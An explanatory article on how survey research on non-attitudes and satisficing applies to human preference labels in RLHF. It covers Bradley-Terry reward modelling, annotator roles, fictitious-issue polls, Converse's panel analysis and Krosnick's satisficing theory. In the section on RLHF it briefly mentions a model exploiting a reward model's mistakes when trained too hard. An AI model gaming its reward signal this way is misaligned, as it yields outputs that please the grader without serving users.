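# Non-attitudes and satisficing: what survey research implies for human preference labels in AI training

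## How is labelling AI responses like answering a survey?

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses a person, called an annotator, judged better, or the score the annotator gave a single response. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these labels in bulk and train their models towards the kind of response that annotators preferred.

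Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that these answers change with the order of the options, the form of the question and how much effort people make. Such answers are called non-attitudes. If annotators do the same when they label AI responses, some of the data used to train AI systems does not reflect preferences. How far the survey findings apply to labelling depends on how similar the two tasks are, and in some respects they are not very similar.

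### From a choice to a trained model

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a pair of responses from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that a recent source would be worth checking. The person comparing them preferred the second. The training data consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

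Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. They use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. The reward model can then score any response, including the great majority that no human will ever read. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because training too hard for a high score leads it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model but usually keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

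That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability the same. Fitting works from the labels to the gap, so if 82 of 100 annotators choose A, the best estimate of the gap is about 1.5. Developers rarely have a hundred labels for one pair, so they fit the reward model to many pairs, and it learns which features of a text are associated with being chosen.

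### What the formula assumes about the person choosing

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which every response to a prompt has a fixed but unknown human-preference reward. The annotator is in effect a noisy instrument for measuring that reward. The noise matters more when the two responses being compared have closer rewards, and the same rewards govern every annotator's choices.

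The formula has no way to represent an annotator who has no opinion. If 100 annotators split 50–50 between responses A and B, it returns a gap of zero. That is right if they all read closely and found the responses equally good, but the formula also returns zero if they all guessed, or if half strongly preferred A and the other half strongly preferred B.

Liu and colleagues treat the assumption that annotators are identical as false in practice, since people differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One common fix is to multiply the gap between the two responses' scores by a reliability number, β, for each annotator. With β at 0.2, a gap of 1.5 gives a 57% chance of choosing A instead of 82%, and with β at zero, the annotator chooses at random. This is about as close as the model comes to representing a non-attitude, but the match is poor. In the simple version, β stays the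 same for one person across all prompts, although someone may have firm views on Python code and none on sonnets. (Some newer models let β vary with the type of prompt.) People without an opinion also don't necessarily choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response, for example, will be fitted as if they had a steady preference.

A more basic objection is that labellers may not have a score in mind for each response before they are asked. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, traces the idea of such a score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single number per option can represent them. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that the person can rank any two options or call them equal. Lambert holds that essentially none of the conditions are met in RLHF. Preferences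 drift during labelling and afterwards, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one. Psychologists would call many of them constructed preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference can still be worth learning from, but the same person might choose differently next week.

### Where human labels remain in use in 2026

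AI training relies less on human preference labels than it did in 2022. Training on tasks with checkable answers, or with a rubric for the grader, is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Preferences matter where no program can check the answer, but rubrics are also used there, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

NVIDIA ran RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) as a separate stage after the training on checkable tasks, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it collected new preference data and trained a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF. Other projects reuse existing data or reward models, so a label can keep influencing models long after it was given. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) included older public preference datasets in its training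 data, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and bought no new labels. Among the leading closed laboratories, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" as one of its crowd workers' jobs in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### The four steps of answering

Psychologists' standard account of how people answer survey questions has four steps, which Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) described in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, turns them into a judgment, and maps the judgment onto one of the available options. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) applied this account to data labelling in *Position*, adding that people can backtrack, for instance when the options make them reconsider what the question meant.

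For an annotator, understanding the question means reading the prompt, both responses and the instructions, and deciding what "better" means. People who are unsure what a question means infer it from the context. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked respondents about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. The bill was favoured by 27.5% of respondents when the question immediately followed a block of questions about inflation, but by only 12.5% after neutral questions, apparently because respondents took it for an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was. An annotator with a vague instruction may similarly infer the meaning of "better" from the last few comparisons.

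The next step is recall. In the South African example, the deciding fact is that Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma. An annotator who doesn't remember this can look it up or rely on what is on the screen. Annotators also have to remember the guidelines, but survey research finds that respondents tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they believe they already know the term. Eckman and colleagues point out that the labelling screen for InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential early RLHF model from 2022, put extra information behind rollovers or links on three of its questions.

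The annotator then has to form a judgment by weighing the considerations. This is easy when one response names the wrong president. It is much harder when one response is short and correct and the other is fuller but contains a small error, because no instruction specifies how much accuracy to give up for completeness. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected hurried and uninterested respondents to give too much weight to whatever stood out. They thought that respondents who know and care little about an issue may build an attitude from superficial cues, such as the attractiveness of the person making the argument. In labelling, the equivalent cues are probably length, formatting and a confident tone.

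Last, the annotator maps the judgment to one of the options, which vary by interface. Lambert contrasts the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint, with a five-point scale, in the style of the public leaderboard Arena, that has a tie in the middle. An annotator who finds two responses equally good can report a tie on the five-point scale but has to favor one response on the eight-point scale. Almost all developers then reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Survey respondents also edit their answers at this stage to stay consistent or look good. Annotators have a similar reason to edit if they know that the developer checks their labels against its own.

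All four steps take effort, and people often settle for an acceptable answer to save some of it, which survey researchers call satisficing.

### Where labelling and surveys part ways

Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling tool as looking much like a web survey, with a question, a set of closed options and a button for the next item. Either can ask for a fact (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or an opinion. Both need accurate answers from the right mix of people.

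One difference is that labelling is more repetitive. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when there are no more, while annotators answer nearly the same question over and over, often until they choose to stop. Practice might make annotators more careful, or boredom might make them less careful. Eckman and colleagues cite work by Beck and others (2024) in which annotators flagged tweets as hateful or offensive less often as the session went on, but the experiment's design could not show why.

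Survey questions are mostly about the respondents themselves, who answer from memory, whereas annotators judge a text in front of them. This is the best reason to doubt that survey findings transfer fully to labelling, since much survey error comes from forgetting and an annotator can reread the response. But rereading doesn't settle which of two replies is kinder or more useful, so an annotator answering that question is still reporting an opinion. Eckman and colleagues note that RLHF labels are often meant to capture opinions, and that opinion questions are the ones most open to influence from context.

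Crowdwork platforms commonly pay annotators by the completed task, so every extra minute of reading lowers their hourly wage, whereas survey respondents get a small reward, if any. On the other hand, a developer can test annotators beforehand, include items with known answers and drop people who do badly. Pollsters don't have this control over their respondents. Theory alone can't establish whether annotators end up more or less careful than survey respondents.

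Surveys and labelling also have different purposes. A pollster wants to estimate what share of a population holds a view, while a developer wants a model that predicts judgments about texts nobody has labelled. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on a single item don't have to mirror the population, as long as the dataset as a whole represents its views. In practice the match is loose. For example, 22% of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi.

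They acknowledge that much of their case consists of hypotheses. The clearest direct test they report comes from Kern and others (2023), who randomly assigned annotators to different versions of a screen for labelling tweets. Annotators applied both the hate speech and offensive language labels more often when asked about them on two separate screens, as survey practice would recommend, than when asked on one. Models trained on the two-screen labels also performed better. This is good evidence that the form of the question matters in labelling, but the annotators were classifying single tweets, which is a different task from choosing between two long responses.

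### When a missing opinion is a defect

A pollster learns something true about the public from a respondent with no opinion, but whether a developer should worry about an annotator with no opinion depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply independent evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public.

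When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its annotators' role was to judge responses as the researchers would. "We are aligning to our preferences," the researchers wrote. They answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and, when selecting annotators, used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off. An annotator in this role doesn't need a personal preference between two responses, but she does need a good idea of which one the researchers would choose. If she lacks that, the researchers can write a clearer rule or decide the case themselves.

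When annotators are asked about a fact, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct, their labels are useful only if they have grounded beliefs about it. Adding more annotators does not make up for a lack of such beliefs. If each of eleven annotators is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is guessing, the majority is right only half the time, however many annotators there are.

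Coyne also allows for labels as evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. For that purpose, an annotator without a view is like a survey respondent without one. If a third of the community doesn't care but the labelling form makes everyone choose an answer, the dataset will wrongly show that everyone cares.

Authority is the least familiar of the roles. Coyne describes a representative group that acts as a "mini-legislature" on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The group's verdict would bind the developer because of who its members are, whether or not the verdict was correct. A legislator may abstain, but recording a guess as a vote is worse than an abstention because it attributes to the public a decision that nobody made.

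Real projects seldom keep the roles apart. InstructGPT annotators had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions did not specify whose sense of those words should count. Coyne expects that, under such instructions, some annotators will follow what they take to be company policy while others consult their own conscience or guess at community standards. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but he has not tested the idea. Mixing the roles also makes it hard for a developer to deal with an annotator who has no view, since nobody has decided whether she needs a clearer rule, more knowledge or permission to abstain.

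## Do people answer questions on which they have no opinion?

Researchers can test this by asking about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented law. Nobody can have an opinion on the law before hearing of it, so anyone who supports or opposes it is giving a non-attitude.

### Laws that nobody passed

In 1947 Sam Gill, a marketing researcher, reported in *Tide* magazine that 70% of the people he polled had given an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. They chose among four statements, ranging from one that called the act a good move for the United States to one that called it worthless, with no option to say they had never heard of it. Gill's poll is still a classic example of a non-attitude, but his article omitted the size and make-up of his sample and how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser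 later searched for records of the study, found none, and concluded that it should count as an anecdote.

Better-documented studies produced lower figures. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviewed the early ones. George Bishop and colleagues had asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that almost nobody could have known about, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. One was the Monetary Control Bill, which Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents took to be an anti-inflation measure. In Britain, *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a "significant minority" of the public would evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

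*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) puts that minority at 10–15%, but its own figures, from a German online panel, were far higher. The study asked 1,288 people whether their opinion of various organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. Among the half who saw no "don't know" button, about 85% gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court" and about 40% of the "Herbert-Schmaar Foundation". They could have skipped the question by clicking "continue", but nobody had told them so. Panel members like these are probably more like annotators than Bishop's respondents were, because they work alone at a screen and about half of those who reported their survey history had completed more than 20 surveys in the past year.

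Results range from 10% to 85%, so no single figure describes the share of people who give non-attitudes. The share depends on the topic, on whether an interviewer is present and, largely, on whether the form lets people say they have no opinion.

### Guessing from the name

Schuman and Presser recorded interviews with 35 of their respondents, most of whom made side remarks as they tried to work out what the bill was. They concluded that people make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about the subject and then give a reasonable answer based on that guess. Smith sets out the reasoning as a syllogism: I support programmes to curb inflation; the Monetary Control Act is a programme to curb inflation; so I support the Monetary Control Act. The second premise is false, because the act was about bank regulation, but the first may be a sincere opinion.

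Nearly two-thirds of those with an opinion on Schuman and Presser's other bill, the Agricultural Trade Act, were in favour of it. If people were answering at random, opinions should have split about evenly for and against.

A stronger demonstration came in 2013, when HuffPost and the pollster YouGov asked new online samples about the Public Affairs Act. HuffPost's *Beware* describes three versions of the question. The first attributed the idea of repeal to "some people" and offered "unsure" as an answer; 15% of 334 respondents took a side, with hardly any difference between the parties. The second attributed the idea to President Obama, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. The third attributed it to Republicans in Congress, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. None of these people had a view on the act, but many based their answer on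 their view of Obama or of congressional Republicans.

Sturgis and Smith found that people in Britain who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue. The effect was larger when the question about interest came first, perhaps because people who have just claimed to follow politics are reluctant to look ignorant. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, though this effect was weaker. If annotators are similar, enthusiasm for a subject doesn't guarantee a real preference, and may make it harder to admit to having none.

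Andersen and colleagues doubt that respondents think as hard as the "educated guess" explanation implies. They point out that an uneven split could also come from people who habitually agree or who favour mild answers. So they timed each response. The average was about three seconds, and quicker answers were more often non-attitudes. When people took a second longer than they usually did, their chance of giving an opinion on an invented body fell by about one percentage point. People who were a second slower on average were three to four points less likely to give one. Both effects are small, and few answers were slow. There was also some sign that the chance rose again among the slowest respondents, so a few of them may have been guessing carefully.

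The name still affected people's answers, however quickly they gave them. Opinions of the Environmental Court were 69% positive and 17% negative. Opinions of the "German Nuclear Forum" were 33% positive and 33% negative, which looks like random answering but could equally reflect a country divided over nuclear power. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people respond to a cue in the name with very little effort, and that more of them give no opinion when the name offers no cue, as with Herbert Schmaar.

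Guesses prompted by the same name lean the same way, so they bias the average of a large number of answers. Random answers would distort it less, because those for and against would cancel out.

### From invented issues to real ones

Studies of invented issues show that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. These studies can't show how often this happens on ordinary questions, where some respondents have real opinions and their answers look the same as everyone else's.

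Testing people's knowledge helps a little in identifying those who have no real opinion. In a 1956 study that Smith describes, between 14% and 47% of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, who could not define a term used in a question gave an opinion anyway. But people can hold a real opinion without knowing the details. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes any increase in the minimum wage on principle, without knowing what it currently is. Learning the figure would not change that opinion.

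Asking the same people again is a better check. Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had data from a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about political issues of the day, such as whether the government should guarantee jobs or send aid to poorer countries. The interviewers began by telling people that not everyone was expected to have an opinion on everything.

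In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) reported that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlations between answers in successive interviews were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Party loyalty was far more stable. Converse thought politicians' opinions were also more stable and that 90% of politicians would probably stay on the same side, but he inferred that number from votes in Congress and had not interviewed the same politicians twice.

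Converse did not think people had changed their minds, because the overall totals had barely moved. Huge numbers of changes in one direction would have had to offset almost as many in the other. If opinions had been drifting, they should have moved further in four years than in two, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. The pattern could come from one other simple process, in which some people deliberately switch sides at every interview, but he dismissed this as nonsensical.

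### The black-and-white model

Converse proposed instead that, on any given issue, some people have opinions that never change and everyone else answers as though flipping a coin. He called this the "black and white" model, and its advantage was that it made exact predictions.

Suppose that of 1,000 people, 400 have fixed views, 200 on each side, and the other 600 answer by flipping a coin at each interview. Between the first two interviews, half of the coin-flippers, 300 people, change sides, so 700 people give the same answer twice. For a two-sided question with an even split, the correlation is the share who stayed minus the share who switched, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The correlation between the first and third interviews is also 0.4, because each coin flip is independent of the earlier ones.

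The third interview allows a sharper test. All 300 switchers must be coin-flippers, so among them the correlation between the second and third answers should be zero. The 700 who did not switch are the 400 with fixed views and 300 coin-flippers who gave the same answer twice by chance. Half of those 300 should switch in the third interview, so 550 people stay and 150 switch, which gives a correlation of 400/700, or 0.57.

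Converse first tried this on the question he thought most likely to fit, which was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. It was abstract enough for many people never to have thought about it, and little had happened between 1956 and 1960 to change the mind of anyone who had. The correlation between the first two waves was 0.24. The model predicted that it would divide into 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and the actual values were 0.004 and 0.49. (The simplified arithmetic above would give 0.39 rather than 0.47. Converse's note states his prediction without showing the calculation.)

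The other issues fitted the model less well. Converse gives the example of a division into 0.07 and 0.35 where the model predicted 0.00 and 0.47. He attributed the misfit to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds, but admitted that no decisive mathematical test could confirm this. The evidence for a strict black-and-white division therefore comes from one question out of eight.

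Converse concluded that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, explained how he reached that figure. About 1,100 people had taken part in all three interviews. Some 80 of them never gave an opinion, another 420 gave one in some interviews but not others, and a further 140 said at least once that it depended. Converse's method counted all of these people as having no attitude. Of the remaining 460, who took a side every time, his model classified a little over 200 as having real opinions and about 250 as answering at random.

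So under the model, nearly half of the people who consistently took sides had a real opinion. The figure of less than 20% depends on the harsh assumption that anyone who answers "no opinion" or "it depends" even once has no attitude. Someone who sees both sides may well answer "it depends" honestly. In the same panel's data, Smith classifies as ambivalence 34% of the answers that took no side in 1956 and 41% of those in 1960.

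### Were the questions to blame?

Critics of Converse accepted that the answers were unstable and that few people had changed their minds, but they disputed his conclusion that many respondents had no real opinion. Pierce and Rose thought of an attitude as a range of positions on a scale, within which a person's answers vary from day to day. Someone whose range straddles the line between "agree" and "disagree" will switch sides even though their attitude hasn't changed.

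They showed how much apparent instability depends on the categories by counting changes in party identification, which Converse treated as the model of a stable attitude. Between 1956 and 1958, 39% of people moved between five categories of party loyalty, but only 20% moved when the categories were Democrat, Independent and Republican. Among those who named one of the two parties both times, 5% switched parties.

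Smith objected to their conclusion because, once you assume that everyone has a stable attitude behind their changeable answers, any amount of change can be explained as variation around it. But other reanalyses of the same panel reached conclusions broadly similar to theirs. Christopher Achen wrote in 1975 that the error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents", meaning that vague questions had produced unreliable answers. Robert Erikson concluded in 1979 that the evidence ruled out a literal reading of the black-and-white model.

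The example of 1,000 people shows why the data were consistent with this argument. Suppose none of them flips a coin. Instead, 500 lean each way, and each person gives the answer that matches their lean about 82% of the time. The remaining answers don't match because the question is vague.

| | 400 with fixed views, 600 flipping coins | 1,000 who all lean one way |
|---|---|---|
| People who switch between two interviews | 300 | 300 |
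| Correlation between any two interviews | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Next correlation, among switchers | 0 | 0 |
| Next correlation, among the others | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Same side in all of three interviews | 550 | 550 |
| Same side in all of four interviews | 475 | 445 |

Three interviews can't distinguish the population in which most people have no opinion from the one in which everybody has one. A fourth interview would begin to distinguish them, but even then the difference is small. The same limit applies to anyone who shows the same annotators a pair of responses three times.

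Converse recognized part of this problem, accepting in a note that for most of his issues, a public with every degree of consistency would fit the data as well as his two groups. For the private-enterprise question, he argued from simplicity that people with intermediate probabilities were "simply not necessary" to explain the data. The table shows that fit alone could do little to decide between the two accounts.

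His reply to the charge of bad questions was better. He went back through the interviews to find people who had brought up a particular issue, such as race, without prompting. Among these people, the correlations for the standard question on that issue were substantially higher, close to those for party loyalty. If the same question works better for people who care about the issue, its wording can't be the whole explanation.

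This old argument matters for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula is based on the critics' assumption that every inconsistent choice is noise around a fixed gap in scores. The people in the right-hand column behave exactly like annotators facing a score gap of 1.5.

### What averaging reveals

If unreliable questions are the trouble, asking several questions on the same subject and averaging the answers should help, because the errors will partly cancel. Ansolabehere, in *Multiple Measures*, a set of lecture slides, gives the algebra. Suppose that each answer is the person's true position plus an independent error. Averaging K questions then gives a correlation between waves of

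V(X) / (V(X) + V(u)/K)

where V(X) is the variance of people's true positions and V(u) is the variance of the error in a single question. If one question gives a correlation of 0.4, V(u) must be one and a half times V(X). An average of five such questions would then correlate at 0.77, and an average of ten at 0.87.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) found this pattern in real survey data. As they averaged more questions about a broad area, such as government involvement in the economy or moral issues, people's positions became steadily more stable, and could be nearly as stable as party identification. The averages also explained presidential votes much better than single questions did. A fixed habit of answering, such as always agreeing, could produce stability, but there is no obvious reason it would predict a vote.

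*Static stability and evolving constraint* (2015) later applied a related method to American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. It used several questions in each policy area to separate people's preferences from the error in individual questions, and found a "surprising degree of preference stability" in all three periods. So the result doesn't depend on one unusual decade or on the wording of Converse's questions.

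But a stable average doesn't mean that everyone has an opinion. Suppose 400 people have firm views across all of economic policy, while the other 600 flip a coin on every question. The average of ten questions would still correlate at 0.87 from one survey to the next, because the coin-flippers' averages would cluster near the middle of the scale and nearly all the variation would come from the 400.

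Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) describe the 2008 finding as showing stable opinions "at least in broad 'issue domains'". That qualification is important because people with a steady position on a broad area may not have an opinion on each proposal within it. Someone can reliably favour a larger role for government and still not have thought about a particular housing bill until an interviewer brings it up. Similarly, an annotator might have a steady taste for direct answers but no preference between the two answers she is comparing.

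### Answers made on the spot

In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation, which assumes neither random answers nor faulty questions. They argued that people hold a mix of favourable and unfavourable considerations on most issues, and answer a question using whichever ones come to mind at the time. The answer is therefore a constructed preference, formed when the question is asked.

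Suppose a woman has ten considerations about foreign aid, seven in favour and three against. When the interviewer asks, three of the ten occur to her at random, and she goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 98 contain at least two considerations in favour, so she will support foreign aid 82% of the time. A population of people like her, half leaning each way, would produce the right-hand column of the table. Her answers vary because she is ambivalent, so a clearer question would not necessarily make them more consistent.

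Converse had considered a version of this too, pointing out that a person pulled equally in both directions would look the same as someone with no opinion. But he thought it absurd that one question could leave some people certain and all the others in exact balance. Zaller and Feldman's account doesn't require an exact balance, since people can lean to different degrees.

In practice, this account differs from Achen's in what a better survey could achieve. If people have a settled position, clearer wording and more questions will bring the measurement closer to it. If they answer from a sample of considerations, the result also depends on what the survey has just brought to mind, and repeating the question in the same setting will not remove that influence. *Public Opinion and the Survey Response* (Swatton, 2025) gives the example of asking whether the government should act to cut carbon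 emissions. Most people agree, but many put lower taxes first when the question mentions both. Critics could reply that these are two different questions, and Swatton himself says respondents are reacting to different propositions, but a person with a settled view on the trade-off would have had it in mind when answering the first question.

### Where the dispute stands

Swatton's summary of current thinking is close to Zaller and Feldman's view. He writes that most people, most of the time, improvise their survey answers with some guidance from a general political outlook or party loyalty, rather than drawing on deeply held views about particular policies. As direct evidence, he cites the finding that people who give an opinion on a non-existent policy tend to follow their party.

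This account fits much of what both sides found. Averages are stable because the outlook is stable, but single answers vary because people have to work out each time what the outlook implies. Most of the data can be explained without assuming that people answer at random, though the data don't rule out that some people do so on some questions.

Political scientists still disagree about how many people have a coherent political outlook and how much of their answers it explains. According to Swatton, such an outlook is strongest among those who follow and understand politics best, while many others give scattered and inconsistent answers. Researchers also dispute the methods for counting the two groups. In 2022 Fowler and colleagues published a study of politically moderate Americans, a group that may include both people with centrist views and people with hardly any views. Swatton judges that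 a 2025 response by Broockman and Lauderdale exposed "major flaws" in the study's method and therefore in its findings.

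## Why do people settle for a good-enough answer?

Converse and his critics disagreed about how many people have real opinions. But even someone who has an opinion can give an answer that doesn't reflect it, because consulting an opinion takes effort and a survey offers little reward for that effort.

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" to describe settling for good-enough solutions to many kinds of problems. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin applied this idea to surveys in 1987. They pointed out that respondents lose essentially nothing by giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one. Krosnick (1991) then developed a fuller theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys*.

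### From careful answers to random ones

The theory places answers on a scale by how thoroughly people carry out the four steps of answering. Optimizing, at one end, means doing all four with care. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes weak satisficing as doing all four less thoroughly. People think less about what the question means, recall fewer considerations, combine them carelessly and choose an option imprecisely. In strong satisficing, at the other end, they skip recall and judgment. They read the question superficially and look to its wording for an answer that will seem reasonable, or choose arbitrarily if the wording doesn't suggest one.

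Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should spend more on railways. An optimizer thinks about crowded trains, fares and taxes before answering. A weak satisficer remembers last week's late train and says yes. A strong satisficer says spending should stay the same because that sounds safe, without thinking about railways at all.

Krosnick's 1991 paper listed six shortcuts that satisficers might take. Most of them have a plausible equivalent in labelling.

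| Shortcut in a survey | Type of satisficing | Possible equivalent in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | Choosing the response read first because nothing seems wrong with it |
| Agreeing with an assertion | Weak | Confirming a label that the screen suggests |
| Choosing to keep things as they are | Strong | None in a simple comparison |
| Giving every item the same rating | Strong | Giving every response 4 out of 5 |
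| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Reporting a tie |
| Picking at random | Strong | Picking at random |

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when the task is hard, when their ability is low and when they have little motivation. A question is difficult if its meaning is unclear or it requires a lot of remembering and mental arithmetic. Distractions and a fast-talking interviewer also make it harder. Ability includes general skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic and having already made up one's mind. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic and believe the survey will be useful, and it falls as they get tired. Many respondents start out wanting to help or to express themselves, but a few questions may be enough to satisfy that wish.

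Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a review of 141 studies, give the theory as a formula:

P(satisficing) = (a1 × difficulty) / (a2 × ability × a3 × motivation)

The a's are weights. If all of them are 1, a task with a difficulty of 2 and a person with an ability of 4 and a motivation of 5 give a satisficing probability of 0.1. Halving the person's motivation raises it to 0.2. On a task twice as hard, the same loss of motivation raises it from 0.2 to 0.4, so losing motivation has a larger effect when the task is difficult. The formula is only a sketch, since nothing keeps the ratio below 1 and motivation has no agreed unit. But it implies that difficulty, low ability and low motivation reinforce one another, which can be tested.

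### Thirteen good qualities in a child

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for evidence in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers had shown 468 people a list of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and self-control, and asked them to rate the importance of each on a five-point scale. All 13 are desirable, so an easy way to answer is to call every one extremely important.

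Of these people, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. As the theory predicts, people with less education varied their ratings less. The variance of a person's ratings, which is zero for someone who gives every quality the same rating, averaged 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates.

The theory also predicted that parents would make more distinctions than people without children, because parents have more reason to think and care about the subject. They did not, and on one measure they made slightly fewer.

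Uniform ratings also affected what the survey seemed to show about people's values. In earlier studies that asked people to rank the qualities, those who put more weight on conformity put much less on self-direction. In the ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12. When Krosnick and Alwin removed everyone who had given at least eight qualities the same rating, the correlation strengthened to −0.47. They attributed the change to satisficing, but removing those people probably caused some of it, because the people who remained rated some qualities well above others. That would make the correlation more negative even if everyone had answered carefully.

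The pair's other paper from that year, *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, used the 1984 survey, which asked people to pick the three most important qualities from the same list. Reversing the list's order changed the share who picked a given quality by as much as 17 percentage points. The effect was generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

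### When uniform ratings are sincere

Survey researchers also call uniform rating "straightlining", and many of them delete the answers of people who do it. *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining* (Reuning and Plutzer, 2020) argues that this can remove careful respondents. A teenager who has never been bullied, for example, should answer "never" to every question about bullying. In a 2006 survey of older Americans, 16.4% of respondents gave the same answer to every statement on a scale of satisfaction with life. The statements all measure much the same thing, so someone fairly satisfied with life might well give the same answer to each.

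Reuning and Plutzer modelled each answer as the person's true position plus a random error, rounded to the nearest option. When the errors are smaller, more of a person's answers fall on the same option. Better questions can therefore produce more uniform answers, at least when all the questions are worded in the same direction.

Uniform ratings are stronger evidence of satisficing when the items differ as much as the 13 qualities do, though some people may sincerely think all 13 are extremely important. The layout of the form also affects data quality. *The impact of grid format questions on survey responses* (Jones, 2024) reports a YouGov experiment in which grids, which put several items with the same answer options on one page, produced worse data than other layouts. Putting too many items in a grid also lowered data quality.

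### How well the theory has held up

Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies published between 1987 and 2015 and counted how often each condition had a statistically significant effect on answer quality.

| Condition | Studies that examined it | Studies that found a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 78 | 58 (74%) |
| Motivation | 57 | 39 (68%) |
| Ability | 64 | 39 (61%) |

On uniform rating, 15 studies reported a result that supported satisficing theory and 12 reported one that contradicted it. On option order, the counts were 22 and 6. Of the 64 studies that examined more than one condition, half found that the conditions interacted. Journals tend to favour positive results, so the true rates of support are probably lower.

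A bigger weakness is that researchers rarely observe satisficing itself. They infer it from patterns such as uniform rating, and if the pattern doesn't appear where the theory predicts, they usually conclude that nobody was satisficing rather than question the theory. The conditions for satisficing are also hard to identify. When two members of the review team read the same study, they agreed only 67% of the time on whether it had measured motivation.

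The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Krosnick's 1999 review cites several studies in which uniform ratings became more common towards the end of a questionnaire, particularly among people with low verbal ability. But *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) compared 50-minute and 35-minute self-completion versions of the European Social Survey in Austria and found no clear gain in data quality from the shorter one. Both versions were long, so people may already have been tired after 35 minutes.

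There is more evidence that people settle for a good-enough answer when a question is difficult, but a question's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Krosnick cites one study in which option order mattered more in questions that were longer and used harder words, and another in which the number of words made no difference.

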